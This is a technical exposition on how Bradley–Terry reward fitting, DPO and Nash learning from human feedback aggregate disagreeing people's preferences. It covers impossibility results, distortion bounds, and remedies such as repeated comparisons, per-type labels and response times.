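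For a single pair, the fit favors the option with the higher average utility if people's utility differences are symmetric around their average. If the average difference m is positive, each person with a difference of m + d has a counterpart with m − d, and their chances of picking a add up to more than 1. This is why none of the rows in the table crossed zero. The fit can therefore handle a population split into two equally large camps, even bitterly opposed ones, better than a population with a small, intensely affected minority.

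In the remaining favourable case, utility differences are small enough for the curve to be nearly straight. The log-odds of each win rate then roughly equal the difference in average utility, so one set of scores can closely match all the win rates, whichever pairs people compare. For differences between −1 and 1, the straight line is never off by more than 2 percentage points. With two responses and β = 1, the cubic term guarantees that the fit orders them correctly if nobody's utility difference exceeds 1 in size and the average difference is more than 1/12, or about 0.08.

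Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't guarantee this premise, since β can be large. The premise is about how consistently people choose. At β = 1, a person whose utilities for two responses differ by 1 picks the preferred one only 73 percent of the time. People may be that inconsistent when comparing two competent summaries that vary in polish, but this is much less likely when they object to an answer on principle, because they would presumably reject it nearly every time.

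A fit can do fairly well even when none of these premises holds exactly. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a dataset of chatbot responses as if three types of user had judged them, one favouring long texts, one short and one medium, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the pooled labels. It ranked 89.6 percent of test pairs in the same order as average utility. Part of the remaining error must come from ordinary training, since a model trained on labels from all three types, with a loss that recovers average utility in the limit, reached only 93.9 percent. DPO matched the average-utility order on 67.4 percent of pairs, and on 71.7 percent when trained with that second loss. The types differed only in their taste for length, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the fit goes wrong on real disagreements, but they do suggest that a mixed population doesn't ruin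 every ranking.

### When every majority agrees with the average

The fit can fail to recover average utility even when the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this in Proposition 3.3 by assigning utilities to three groups of people, who always pick the response they value more.

| | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Average utility |
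|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Response b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Response c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Response a beats both rivals by 60 to 40, and b beats c by 90 to 10, so every majority agrees with the order of the averages. The earlier population in which 60 percent ranked a first had the same win rates, so the fit again puts b first, although a's average utility is more than twice b's. Theorem 3.2 doesn't apply because the deviations have very different spreads. They are +4 and −6 for a, while everyone's deviation for c is zero.

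The choices here have no noise, so the flattening of the logistic choice curve can't cause the error. Siththaranjan and colleagues trace it to the Borda score, which flattens utilities in a different way. Each person's ranking gives a response a percentile among all the responses, and its Borda score is the average of those percentiles over people. A tie, including a response's tie with itself, counts as half a win. Percentiles don't depend on how far apart the utilities are, so the 60 percent who value a at 10 would give it the same percentile if they valued it at 4.

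If a person's utilities for many responses follow a bell curve, a response's percentile rises steeply with utility near the mean and levels off at both ends. A response two standard deviations above that person's mean is at the 98th percentile. Raising it another two standard deviations adds the same amount of utility as the first two did, but only about 2 percentile points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this underweighting is always bad. Regression would give the low-income students in their example proper weight, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. That is a reason not to target average utility, at least when some of the strong preferences are malicious or exaggerated. It is a weaker reason to use the logistic fit, because that fit discounts a student's need for a grant just as much as a fanatic's demand.

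### Why no other loss can fix it

A developer might look for a loss that recovers the average in the 80/20 example. In a second population, everyone agrees that a is worse than b by 0.348, so each person picks a with probability σ(−0.348), or 41.4 percent.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, a minus b | −1 for 80%, +5 for 20% | −0.35 for everyone |
| Average difference | +0.2 | −0.35 |
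| Variance of the differences | 5.76 | 0 |
| Win rate of a | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Better response on average | a | b |

Suppose each comparison comes from a different person, chosen at random. In both populations, *a* wins each comparison with probability 41.4 percent, independently of the others. A million comparisons from the first population have the same distribution as a million from the second, so they contain no evidence about which population produced them.

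Take any procedure that turns records into scores, with any loss, network and amount of data, and let p be its chance of ranking a above b. The records have the same distribution in both populations, so p is the same for both. The procedure is right with probability p in the first and at most 1 − p in the second, so its chance of being right can't exceed 1/2 in both. The logistic fit is exactly right about the second population, so it must be wrong about the first, and a loss that corrected this would be wrong about the second.

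Adding more responses doesn't necessarily help distinguish the two populations. If we add a hundred that everyone in both populations values exactly as much as b, response a still wins 41.4 percent of its comparisons with each of them, and all other comparisons split evenly. The two populations therefore still produce identical records.

The variance expansion can't recover the average utility either, because its correction depends on the variance, which differs between the two populations even though their records are the same. Shirali and colleagues prove this limit more generally, for any estimator that minimises a sum of losses over anonymous records. The expected value of such a loss depends on the population only through its win rates, so two populations with the same win rates must get the same estimate.

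Real preference datasets can come close to one comparison per person. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. To recover the average utility, they use repeated comparisons, in which one person judges the same pair of answers several times. But a Chatbot Arena user's few votes would seldom have been on the same pair.

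### What the published proofs assume about choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues published the first of these impossibility results, Theorem 3.4, for people who always pick the response they value more. In one of their populations, half the people value b 3 units more than a and the other half value it 1 unit less, for an average difference of +1. In the other, half value b 1 unit more and half value it 3 units less, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so their choices can't be used to tell which response has the higher average utility.

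Their proof depends on people choosing without noise. If the same people chose by the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, b would win 61 percent of comparisons in the first population and 39 percent in the second, and the logistic fit would rank the responses correctly in both. The impossibility still holds under Bradley–Terry choices, as the 80/20 example shows, but it requires groups of unequal size.

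Theorem 2.2 of Procaccia and colleagues shows that the error in average utility can be arbitrarily large even when choices follow Bradley–Terry and there are only two, equally common types. In their first population, both types value b above a by ln 2, or 0.69, so a wins a third of comparisons. In their second, one type strongly prefers b, and the other prefers a by just enough to keep a's win rate at a third. For example, if the first type values b 6.91 above a and the second values it 0.69 below, the average difference is 3.11. No algorithm can return both 0.69 and 3.11 from the same records, and the gap between the two averages grows without limit as the first type's preference for b gets stronger.

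Both averages favour b, so this proof doesn't show that the order can be wrong. By the symmetry argument, the order can't be wrong with two equally common types and a single pair. The error in the score gap would still affect later training. At λ = 1, starting from equal probabilities, the language model writes b 67 percent of the time with a gap of 0.69 and 96 percent of the time with a gap of 3.11.

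Proposition 5.1 in Shirali and colleagues' paper allows any continuous choice curve. They start with an arbitrary population, multiply everyone's utilities by a large number γ, and then add people who are indifferent between all responses until the original people make up a share 1/γ of the population. The average utilities don't change, because the larger utilities offset the smaller share. But as γ grows, indifferent people supply nearly all the comparisons, so the recorded choices between any two responses approach an even split, whichever has the higher average utility.

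They conclude that no method can rank responses by average utility better than chance for every population, if the amount of data it needs may depend only on the average utilities. Their proof covers many more choice models than the other two, but it also leaves more room for exceptions. For any particular γ the records still differ slightly from coin flips, and the argument needs utilities without an upper limit. If choice probabilities rose linearly over the whole range of people's utility differences, single comparisons would reveal the average exactly.

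| | How people choose | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | They always pick the response they value more | The order of the averages can differ when the records are the same |
| Procaccia and colleagues | Bradley–Terry, two equally common types | The size of the average difference can be wrong by any amount |
| Shirali and colleagues | Any continuous choice curve | No fixed amount of data guarantees an order better than chance |

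These results don't rule out recovering the average for some populations. Procaccia and colleagues mention earlier work by Zhang and colleagues (2022) that can identify a mixture of types when there are enough alternatives. Such a result must exclude populations like the one with a hundred equally good responses, where the records fit both a mixed population and a uniform one. A developer who relies on it therefore needs an assumption about people's utilities as well as evidence from their choices.

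The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much recovering average utility depends on what the model assumes about the distribution of utilities. In one version, the reward model gives each response a mean and a variance, and treats the utilities of two responses as independent draws from normal distributions. This can correct the ranking in the example with 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the model assigns a very wide spread to response a, it can match all three win rates arbitrarily closely, and it then ranks a first, as average utility does. But a normal distribution is symmetric, so the model always predicts that the response with the higher mean wins more than half the time. If a wins 41.4 percent of the time on a single pair, the model will infer that a has the lower mean, which is right for the population that agrees but wrong for the 80/20 population.

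## How much average utility can be lost

When a method picks the wrong response, the loss in average utility may be small or large. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves with unlimited data. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average utility, while a method with a distortion of 2 can lose up to half of it.

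They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model, all with the same β. On this scale, β is the log-odds that a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0. At β = 5, people pick the response worth 0 in 0.7 percent of such choices.

The earlier 80/20 population fits this setting if we divide its utilities by 5 and raise β from 1 to 5, which changes nobody's choices. After rescaling, 80 percent of people value a at 0 and b at 0.2, and the other 20 percent value a at 1 and b at 0. The averages are 0.20 for a and 0.16 for b. The logistic fit still picks b, so the ratio is 0.20/0.16 = 1.25.

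The ratio also depends on where zero is. If the larger group values a at 0.8 and b at 1, every choice stays the same and the fit still loses 0.04, but the averages are now 0.84 and 0.80, so the ratio is only 1.05. Distortion therefore requires a common unit and a meaningful zero, such as the utility of a useless response, and comparisons can't supply either.

### Two straight lines around the choice curve

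The bounds rest on a lemma that relates win rates to average utility. Let d be one person's utility for response x minus their utility for response y, so that d lies between −1 and 1. The person's chance of picking x exceeds one half by σ(βd) − ½. Plotted against d at β = 5, this excess is a curve with slope 1.25 at d = 0, and the straight line joining its points at d = 0 and d = 1 has slope 0.493.

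The curve bends downwards for positive d, so it stays below 1.25 · d. For negative d it bends upwards and stays below 0.493 · d. In both cases,

σ(5d) − ½ ≤ 1.25 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y).

If d is positive, we get the right-hand side from 1.25 · u(x) − 1.25 · u(y) by subtracting less of u(y), which can't reduce the total because u(y) isn't negative. If d is negative, we get it from 0.493 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y) by adding more of u(x), which can't reduce the total because u(x) isn't negative. The proof needs utilities to start at zero for these two steps.

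The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so it survives averaging over people who disagree. Writing A for average utility,

(win rate of x over y) − ½ ≤ 1.25 · A(x) − 0.493 · A(y).

If x wins at least half its comparisons with y, the left-hand side is not negative, and A(y) is at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times A(x). For any β, the two slopes are β/4 and σ(β) − ½, and their ratio is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

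At β = 5, a response that beats every rival therefore has at least 39 percent of the highest average utility.

### The loss no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with one comparison per person can guarantee a better factor than this. Their proof uses a population in which a small group strongly prefers one response and everyone else mildly prefers the others.

Suppose β = 5, 19.9 percent of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, and the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Then a wins 0.199 · 0.993 + 0.801 · 0.378 = 0.50 of its comparisons with any other response. The other responses tie with each other, because each person values them all the same. Every win rate is therefore one half, but a has an average utility of 0.199 and each other response has 0.080, a ratio of 2.48.

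With 100 responses, there are 100 such populations, one for each choice of a. They all produce the same coin flips, so a method has to behave the same way in each. In at least one of them, it picks the best response no more than 1 percent of the time, and the ratio there is 2.45. With two responses, a random guess is right half the time and the ratio is 1.43. The ratio approaches its limit of 2.53 as the number of responses grows and the majority's mild preference shrinks to zero.

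Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that choosing each pair based on earlier answers doesn't help. If each person makes several comparisons, some methods might detect the small group from the pattern of its answers. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to methods, such as Borda count, that give a response no more than an equal share of the output if it loses to every rival.

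The ratio is highest when there is little utility to lose. If the majority values the other responses at 0.01 and we adjust the group sizes to keep the win rates even, the ratio reaches 2.53, but the average utilities are only 0.025 and 0.010. The largest absolute loss from this construction at β = 5 is 0.21, which occurs when the majority values the other responses at about 0.35 and the ratio is 2.0.

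### The bound for RLHF without a KL constraint

Without a KL constraint, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest fitted reward, which is the Borda winner if the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. Let w be this response, s the response with the highest average utility, and M the average utility of a response drawn from the comparison data.

Borda scores average one half over the comparison data, so w's score is at least that. By the lemma, M is then at most 2.53 · A(w). Also, w's score is at least as high as s's. Applying the lemma's upper limit to w and the matching lower limit to s gives

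1.25 · A(w) − 0.493 · M ≥ 0.493 · A(s) − 1.25 · M.

Replacing M with its limit gives A(s) ≤ 6.4 · A(w). The proof relates w to s only through the responses that both are compared with, so the factor of 2.53 enters twice.

Gölz and colleagues also construct populations that set a minimum for Borda's distortion. In these, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the eventual winner narrowly beats, while a much better response hardly appears in the data. Borda's true distortion lies somewhere between the last two columns:

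| β | Picks worth 0 over worth 1 | Unavoidable factor | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

None of these figures depends on the number of responses. In the older theory of distortion, which assumes people always pick what they value more, Borda's distortion is infinite, and even the best randomised rule gets worse as responses are added. Here, the noise in people's choices keeps the loss bounded.

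### How a KL constraint can make it worse

With a KL constraint, Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with the best policy within the same KL distance of the starting model (the reference policy). They prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β under this constraint. (The usual KL penalty is equivalent to a fixed KL limit, since every solution to the penalised problem also solves a problem with a fixed limit.) DPO has the same distortion because it reaches the same policies.

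Their example has two responses, a and b, and many responses of a third kind, c. The following calculation uses β = 5.

| | 6.3% of people | 93.7% of people | Average utility | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 4.8% |
| Response b | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 6.9% |
| Responses of kind c | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | n/a |

People prefer a to b in 69 percent of direct comparisons. But the data contain about 600 responses of kind c, so nearly every comparison involving a or b is against one of those, and b beats them slightly more often than a does. The fit therefore gives b a higher reward than a. Without a KL constraint this wouldn't matter, because c has the highest reward and the highest average utility.

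Now suppose the starting model almost never writes c and splits its output evenly between a and b. A KL limit of 1 allows the model to move all its output to a or to b, since either requires a KL divergence of ln 2 = 0.69, but it doesn't allow c to become common. RLHF moves the output to b, although the best policy would move it to a, which has 3.0 times the average utility of b. The fitted rewards of a and b differ by less than 0.4, an example of the small reward errors that Halpern and colleagues warn strong optimisation can magnify.

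As β rises, Gölz and colleagues shrink the small group and adjust the utilities, and the ratio grows as e^β/(10β). The ratio is 220 at β = 10 and about 22,000 at β = 15.

These ratios require a starting model that almost never writes c. At β = 10 with the same KL limit, if responses of kind c have a total starting probability of one in a million, RLHF can still raise them to about 9 percent of the output, and the ratio is only 1.2. If their starting probability is one in 10^50, the ratio is about 24. The theorem shows that no bound like the quadratic one for Borda can hold in general, but this construction is a poor guide to what happens when a starting model sometimes writes the answers that people like.

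Gölz and colleagues prove that if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any value of β.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback avoids these failures because it treats the win rates as payoffs in a game instead of reducing them to one score per response. Two players each choose a policy within the KL limit, and each policy produces a response. A player's payoff is the chance that people prefer its response minus the chance that they prefer the other player's. The method returns an equilibrium policy, which does as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

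Without a KL constraint, this policy is the maximal lottery. Suppose a beats b by 60 to 40, b beats c by 70 to 30, and c beats a by 80 to 20. The maximal lottery picks a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. Against b, it wins by 20 points when it picks a and loses by 40 points when it picks c, which is half as likely, so it breaks even on average. It also breaks even against a and c, so no other choice can beat it.

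The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with every policy inside the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Applying the lemma once to the comparison with that policy gives the factor of 2.53 at β = 5, the same as the unavoidable factor. The guarantee doesn't depend on the starting model, the KL limit or how often people compare each pair, provided they compare every pair sometimes. In the example with a, b and c, Nash learning uses the direct comparisons between a and b and moves almost entirely to a.

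Borda can achieve higher average utility than Nash learning for some populations, even though Nash learning has the best worst case. Suppose people always pick the response they value more. If 51 percent value x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0, while 49 percent value x at 0, y at 1 and z at 0.5, then a 51 percent majority prefers x to each alternative. Nash learning therefore always returns x, which has an average utility of 0.51. If people compare all pairs equally often, Borda picks y, which has an average utility of about 0.95.

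### From worst cases to typical ones

The size of the guarantee depends on β, which in turn depends on what counts as a utility of 0 and of 1. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1 percent of the time. That gives a β of 4.6 and a factor of 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. If people made that mistake only once in a million choices, β would be 13.8 and the factor 6.9. β could need to be that high if the set of responses includes something nearly everyone finds appalling.

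The worst cases also occur only when people disagree strongly. Brodkey and colleagues prove a tighter bound for any policy that no permitted rival can beat, which includes the Nash policy. The bound depends on the difference between the average utility people would get if each received their own favourite response and the average utility of the best single policy. At β = 5, the Nash policy falls short of the best single policy by at most 1.53 times that difference. If personal favourites would give 0.85 and the best single policy gives 0.80, Nash learning achieves at least 0.72, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1.11 times as high. If everyone has the same favourite and the KL limit allows it, the loss is zero.

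Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when the comparison data come from the starting model itself, which would rule out the mismatch behind the exponential result. In a 2026 reply on this mismatch, Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards, limiting how extreme they can be, before training the language model. According to Brodkey and colleagues, this analysis shows that distortion grows at most in proportion to β when both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the starting model. Nash learning has the same rate of growth, but the constant for RLHF may be larger, so the result doesn't show how RLHF compares with the factor of 2.53 at β = 5.

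There is little evidence about typical losses. Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, simulated one comparison per person in the training data, and measured welfare from held-out people's ratings. They calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups. With noiseless choices, where the theoretical bound is infinite, Nash learning's distortion for its worst-served group averaged 1.28. At β = 4 it averaged 1.27, compared with a worst-case factor of 2.07. Because the whole population was one of the six groups, its distortion can't have been higher on average than the worst-served group's.

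In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The figure for Nash learning with noiseless choices was 1.36. Both tests treat one person's rating as equal to another's, and neither includes RLHF. The results suggest that ordinary disagreement lowers average utility far less than the worst case does, at least for Nash learning with a handful of options.

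The coffee test also shows that a good average can hide losses for particular groups. Serving the four coffees at random gave a worst-group ratio of 1.12, better than Nash learning's, although Nash learning raised overall welfare.

### Leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, so Gölz and colleagues apply their results to it directly. They treat each language model as a response, and its average utility is how useful its answers are, on average, to a random user with a random prompt. If the site drew the two models in each comparison independently, then at β = 5 the top-ranked model's average utility could be less than a third of another model's, but no less than about a sixth.

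Chatbot Arena doesn't sample that way, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues note that the loss can be unbounded under some ways of pairing models, though they don't show that this is true of Chatbot Arena's procedure. Each user also casts so few votes that the data are close to the one-comparison setting of the lower bound.

Even a perfect fit to the votes wouldn't rule out a large loss. In the coin-flip population, equal scores fit the votes perfectly, but one response is about 2.5 times as useful as the rest. Gölz and colleagues ask whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would make better leaderboards. Maximal lotteries would keep the factor of 2.53 regardless of how the site paired its models, but they give each model a probability of being chosen instead of a rank, and most models could get a probability of zero.

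## Which additional data makes average utility recoverable

A win rate averages people's chances of picking a response, while average utility averages the utility differences behind those chances. If each person gives only one anonymous answer, no loss can recover average utility from win rates. A developer who wants average utility therefore also has to record further answers from the same person, the group the person belongs to, how long they took to answer, or a richer judgment than a choice between two responses.

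### Repeated comparisons

Suppose one person compared a and b so often that we knew their chance p of picking a. At β = 1, the log-odds of p equal that person's utility difference, and averaging them over people would give the average difference exactly. Aiyer and Shao work out how few repeats are enough. They start from a series for the log-odds:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

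The chance that a person picks option a k times in a row is p^k, so k answers from one person are enough to estimate the first k terms. A single answer provides only the first term, 2p − 1, whose average over people contains the same information as the win rate.

One of their methods is to ask each person d times to choose between a and b. If the person picks a W times, their score is H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Someone who picks a three times out of three scores 1.83, and someone who picks it twice scores 0.5. On average, a person's score equals the sum of the first d terms of their series. The table shows this method applied to the earlier 80/20 population, in which a is worse than b by 1 for 80 percent of people and better by 5 for the rest.

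| Answers per person | Average score, difference −1 | Average score, difference +5 | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.46 | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.82 | 1.81 | −0.29 |
| 10 | −0.99 | 2.86 | −0.22 |
| 40 | −1.00 | 4.02 | +0.004 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 4.61 | +0.12 |
| No limit | −1.00 | 5.00 | +0.20 |

The population average doesn't turn positive until the 39th answer. The first few repeats make the average worse because the series converges quickly for the majority with mild preferences and slowly for people who almost always pick a.

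A more obvious method estimates each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood and averages the estimates. Aiyer and Shao put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method restricts each estimate to between −1 and 1. If a person's true difference is 1, sampling error can only lower the estimate. At β = 1, the estimate for such a person averages about 0.91 after 100 repeats of the comparison and 0.99 after 10,000.

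Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two responses. To rank the responses correctly, the obvious method needs a number of repeats that grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². With scores based on the series, the error shrinks exponentially as repeats accumulate, so the number of repeats needed grows only as ln(1/Δ). Halving Δ quadruples the number of repeats for the obvious method but adds only a constant for the series-based scores. Aiyer and Shao also reach the logarithmic rate by keeping the limited estimates and replacing each possible value with a corrected one from a precomputed table.

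No method can improve on the logarithm. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so two populations with the same averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d produce each sequence with the same probability. Their average log-odds can still differ, because the log-odds are not a polynomial in p.

For example, suppose 31.9 percent of people value a 5 above b and the rest value it 1 below. The average difference is +0.91, but a wins half its comparisons. In the mirror-image population, 31.9 percent value a 5 below b and the rest value it 1 above, so the average difference is −0.91. If everyone answers twice, 36 percent of people in both populations pick a both times, 36 percent pick b both times and 27 percent pick each once, so the second answer doesn't help tell the populations apart. A third answer does, because 33 percent of people pick a all three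 times in the first population and 27 percent do in the second.

Aiyer and Shao also give a randomised method whose average number of repeats stays constant however small Δ is. For each person, a program draws a random number K and collects K answers. It adds up the terms of the series that those answers cover, dividing each term by the probability that K is large enough to reach it. For example, if K is at least three for one person in four, the third term is multiplied by four for those people. Once a person has picked each response at least once, all later terms are zero, so the program can stop at the first answer that differs from the earlier ones.

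That constant depends heavily on how consistently people choose. In the version with no cap on K, the average number of answers must exceed 1 + e^β, which is 3.7 at β = 1 and 149 at β = 5. Aiyer and Shao ran all their experiments at β = 1, where people pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 27 percent of the time. In those experiments, a capped version needed between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average as Δ fell from 0.06 to 0.002. Some experiments took their utilities from Chatbot Arena votes, but a program simulated the answers, so no real user answered the same question twice.

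### Whether repeated answers are independent

These results assume that each repeat is an independent draw with the same p. A person who sees the same two answers again a minute later will probably remember what they chose. If everybody repeats their first choice, each person's score is H(d) or −H(d), and the population average is the win rate on a larger scale. In the 80/20 population, ten such answers give an estimate of −0.50, which is further from the truth than the estimate from a single answer.

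Waiting a few weeks between repeats would help people forget their earlier choices, but their circumstances and tastes might also change. A leaderboard could instead get fresh answers from the same two language models each time. A person's choices would then vary with the quality of the answers as well as with the person's own noise. The logistic curve would also compress large differences within one person's record, much as it does across people.

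*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in preference data reflects lasting differences between people, forced choices by people whose real answer was neither response, or both. To find out, it studies asking the same person to judge a pair again and giving people an option to abstain. The two complement each other. If someone with no preference always picks the answer on the left and the developer never swaps the sides, repeats alone would record a very strong preference. An option to abstain lets that person report having no preference.

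Aiyer and Shao also assume that everyone shares a known β. If β is the same for everyone but the developer has the wrong value, all the average differences change by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. If β varies, people who choose more consistently get more weight, as in any average of log-odds.

### Two labels from one person

Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that needs only two labels from the same person, which may be about different prompts. The developer has to know that the same person gave both labels, but not who that person is.

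The correction uses the variance expansion, which relates the win rate to the average utility difference and its variance across people. To estimate the variance, Shirali and colleagues train a second model to predict how one person will answer two questions. Let J₁ be its predicted chance that a person would pick a both times if asked about the same pair twice, and J₂ the chance that they would pick a and then b. The sum J₁ + J₂ is the win rate, and the variance of people's utility differences is roughly

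V = [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(m)²,

where m is the average difference according to the language model in training. The numerator is the variance of people's chances of picking a, and dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts it into units of utility. Training then fits the corrected win rate, σ(m) + ½ · α · σ″(m) · V, to the labels. The theory sets α to 1, and ordinary DPO corresponds to α = 0.

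The correction works well when disagreement is mild and symmetric. If half the population values a and b equally and the other half values a by 2 more than b, the true average difference is 1, the ordinary fit gives 0.80 and the corrected fit gives 1.01. But in the 80/20 population, where the true average is +0.2, the correction moves the fitted gap from −0.35 to −0.55 if training starts from equal scores. The formula always enlarges the fitted gap, which is appropriate only if disagreement has shrunk the gap without reversing it. It also misses most of the variance, giving 1.4 instead of 5.76 when evaluated at the true average, because the logistic curve is nearly flat where the minority's preferences lie.

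No correction based on two labels can remove this problem for a single pair. The two mirror-image populations above give the same distribution of double answers, so any such correction will be wrong for at least one of them.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in their simulation with 40 responses and three types of user. DPO favoured responses in the middle, while average utility was highest for responses on either side. With α = 1, the corrected method already favoured responses on the two sides, and larger values of α brought it closer to the best policy. A correction stronger than the theoretical one worked better, possibly because the variance was underestimated.

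The second model may be harder to get right in practice. V depends on how one person would answer the same question twice, but most training examples would pair questions about different prompts. The model therefore has to generalise to a case that is rare in its training data, and any error carries over into the correction.

### A label from every type

A developer who can sort people into types with similar utilities can ask one person of each type about every pair. For such data, Shirali and colleagues give a loss that uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. Minimizing it recovers average utility exactly in the limit of infinite data.

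Suppose there are two equally common types. For one type, the second response is worse than the first by 1, and for the other it is better by 2. The probability that both types pick the second response is 0.269 · 0.881 = 0.237, and the probability that both pick the first is 0.731 · 0.119 = 0.087. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.72, or e, which is the exponential of the summed differences, −1 + 2 = 1. This happens because σ(L)/σ(−L) = e^L for a type with difference L, and multiplying these ratios across types adds the exponents.

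The loss on a unanimous pair is therefore

−ln σ(N · t),

where N is the number of types and t is the score gap in favour of the response they all picked. With unlimited data, the fit sets N · t equal to the summed difference, so the fitted gap is the average, here 0.5. Types with more intense preferences count fully because they are the hardest to bring into agreement with the others.

The drawback is that the two types disagree 68 percent of the time, and the loss discards all those cases. The discarded share grows with the number of types and the strength of their disagreement. We can treat the 80/20 population as five equally common types, four with a difference of −1 and one with +5. Unanimous verdicts correctly favour a by e to 1, but only 0.7 percent of cases are unanimous, so each usable record requires about 700 labels.

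Shirali and colleagues prove that, with Bradley–Terry choices and more than three types, no consistent loss of a certain kind can use split verdicts, even though these surely contain information about people's preferences. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give them.

How often types split depends on how utility is distributed among them as well as on its average. If both types valued the second response 0.5 above the first, the average would be the same as in the example with −1 and 2, and unanimous verdicts would again favour the second response by e to 1. But the types would split 47 percent of the time instead of 68 percent. To recover the average, a loss that responded to split verdicts would have to give the same answer for both populations, with no information about which one produced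 the data.

The theorem doesn't apply if the developer fits a separate reward model for each type. The developer then averages the models' scores, weighting each type by its size, relabels the comparisons with this average, and runs DPO on the new labels. This method uses every label and doesn't require each type to judge every pair, but the developer has to train and store a model for every type. People within a type also have to agree. If they don't, the logistic fit underweights strong preferences inside that type, and averaging over types can't correct this.

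In the earlier test on relabelled chatbot responses, Shirali and colleagues used this loss to raise agreement with average utility by 4.3 percentage points, for both reward models and DPO. But to build the training set, they repeatedly sampled the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed. The test therefore shows how well the loss works when unanimous labels are plentiful, but not how hard it would be to collect those labels from people.

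### Response times

An interface can record response times in the background, so collecting them requires no extra work from annotators. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that one choice and one response time from each anonymous person are enough to identify average utility, if people decide according to the drift-diffusion model.

In that model, a person's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average speed equal to their utility difference v. They pick the first response if the evidence reaches a threshold b, and the second if it reaches −b. The chance of picking the first response is σ(2bv), so without response times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

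Decision times can distinguish populations that have the same win rate. At β = 1, the minority in the 80/20 population, whose utility difference is 5, decide in 0.10 time units on average, while the majority take 0.23. People who pick the minority's favourite therefore take 0.17 on average, and people who pick the other response take 0.23. In the population with the same win rate where everyone agrees, people take 0.25 on average whichever response they pick.

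The method turns each response time into a weight, makes the weight positive or negative according to the choice, and averages the results. Exactly one smooth weight function makes this average equal v for every value of v, so it also gives the correct average for any mixture of people. At β = 1, the weight is 8.0 units of utility for a choice made after 0.05 time units, 3.0 after 0.1, 0.65 after 0.2 and 0.03 after 0.4.

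The weights depend on the threshold b, which the method estimates from the quickest responses. For a large number λ, the average of e^(−λ · time) shrinks roughly as e^(−b√(2λ)), so b can be estimated from the logarithm of that average. Comparing the averages at λ and 4λ removes the largest error. The paper proves that the estimate converges when λ grows very slowly with the amount of data, but b takes more data to estimate well than the average utility does. The estimate depends most on very quick answers, which in a real interface would include accidental clicks.

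If utilities are a weighted sum of known features, the same approach recovers the average weights, and the distortion falls to 1. In simulations, the approach's error kept shrinking as data accumulated, while that of a Bradley–Terry fit levelled off.

The test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. The target was the average of separate Bradley–Terry fits for each participant, and the test compared only the direction of the estimated preferences, which had two components. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998 with response times and at most 0.994 without them, so response times reduced the angle between the estimate and the target from about 6 degrees to under 4. The error was already small without response times, and the task involved far less reading than comparing chatbot answers.

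Reading time is a serious complication when people compare language model answers. If reading adds 0.1 time units to every response time, a person who decides in 0.1 appears to take 0.2, and the weight of their choice falls from 3.0 to 0.65. The paper discusses adjustments for time not spent deciding and for people with different thresholds. But the time needed to read two answers varies with their length and with the reader, and it may be much longer than the decision.

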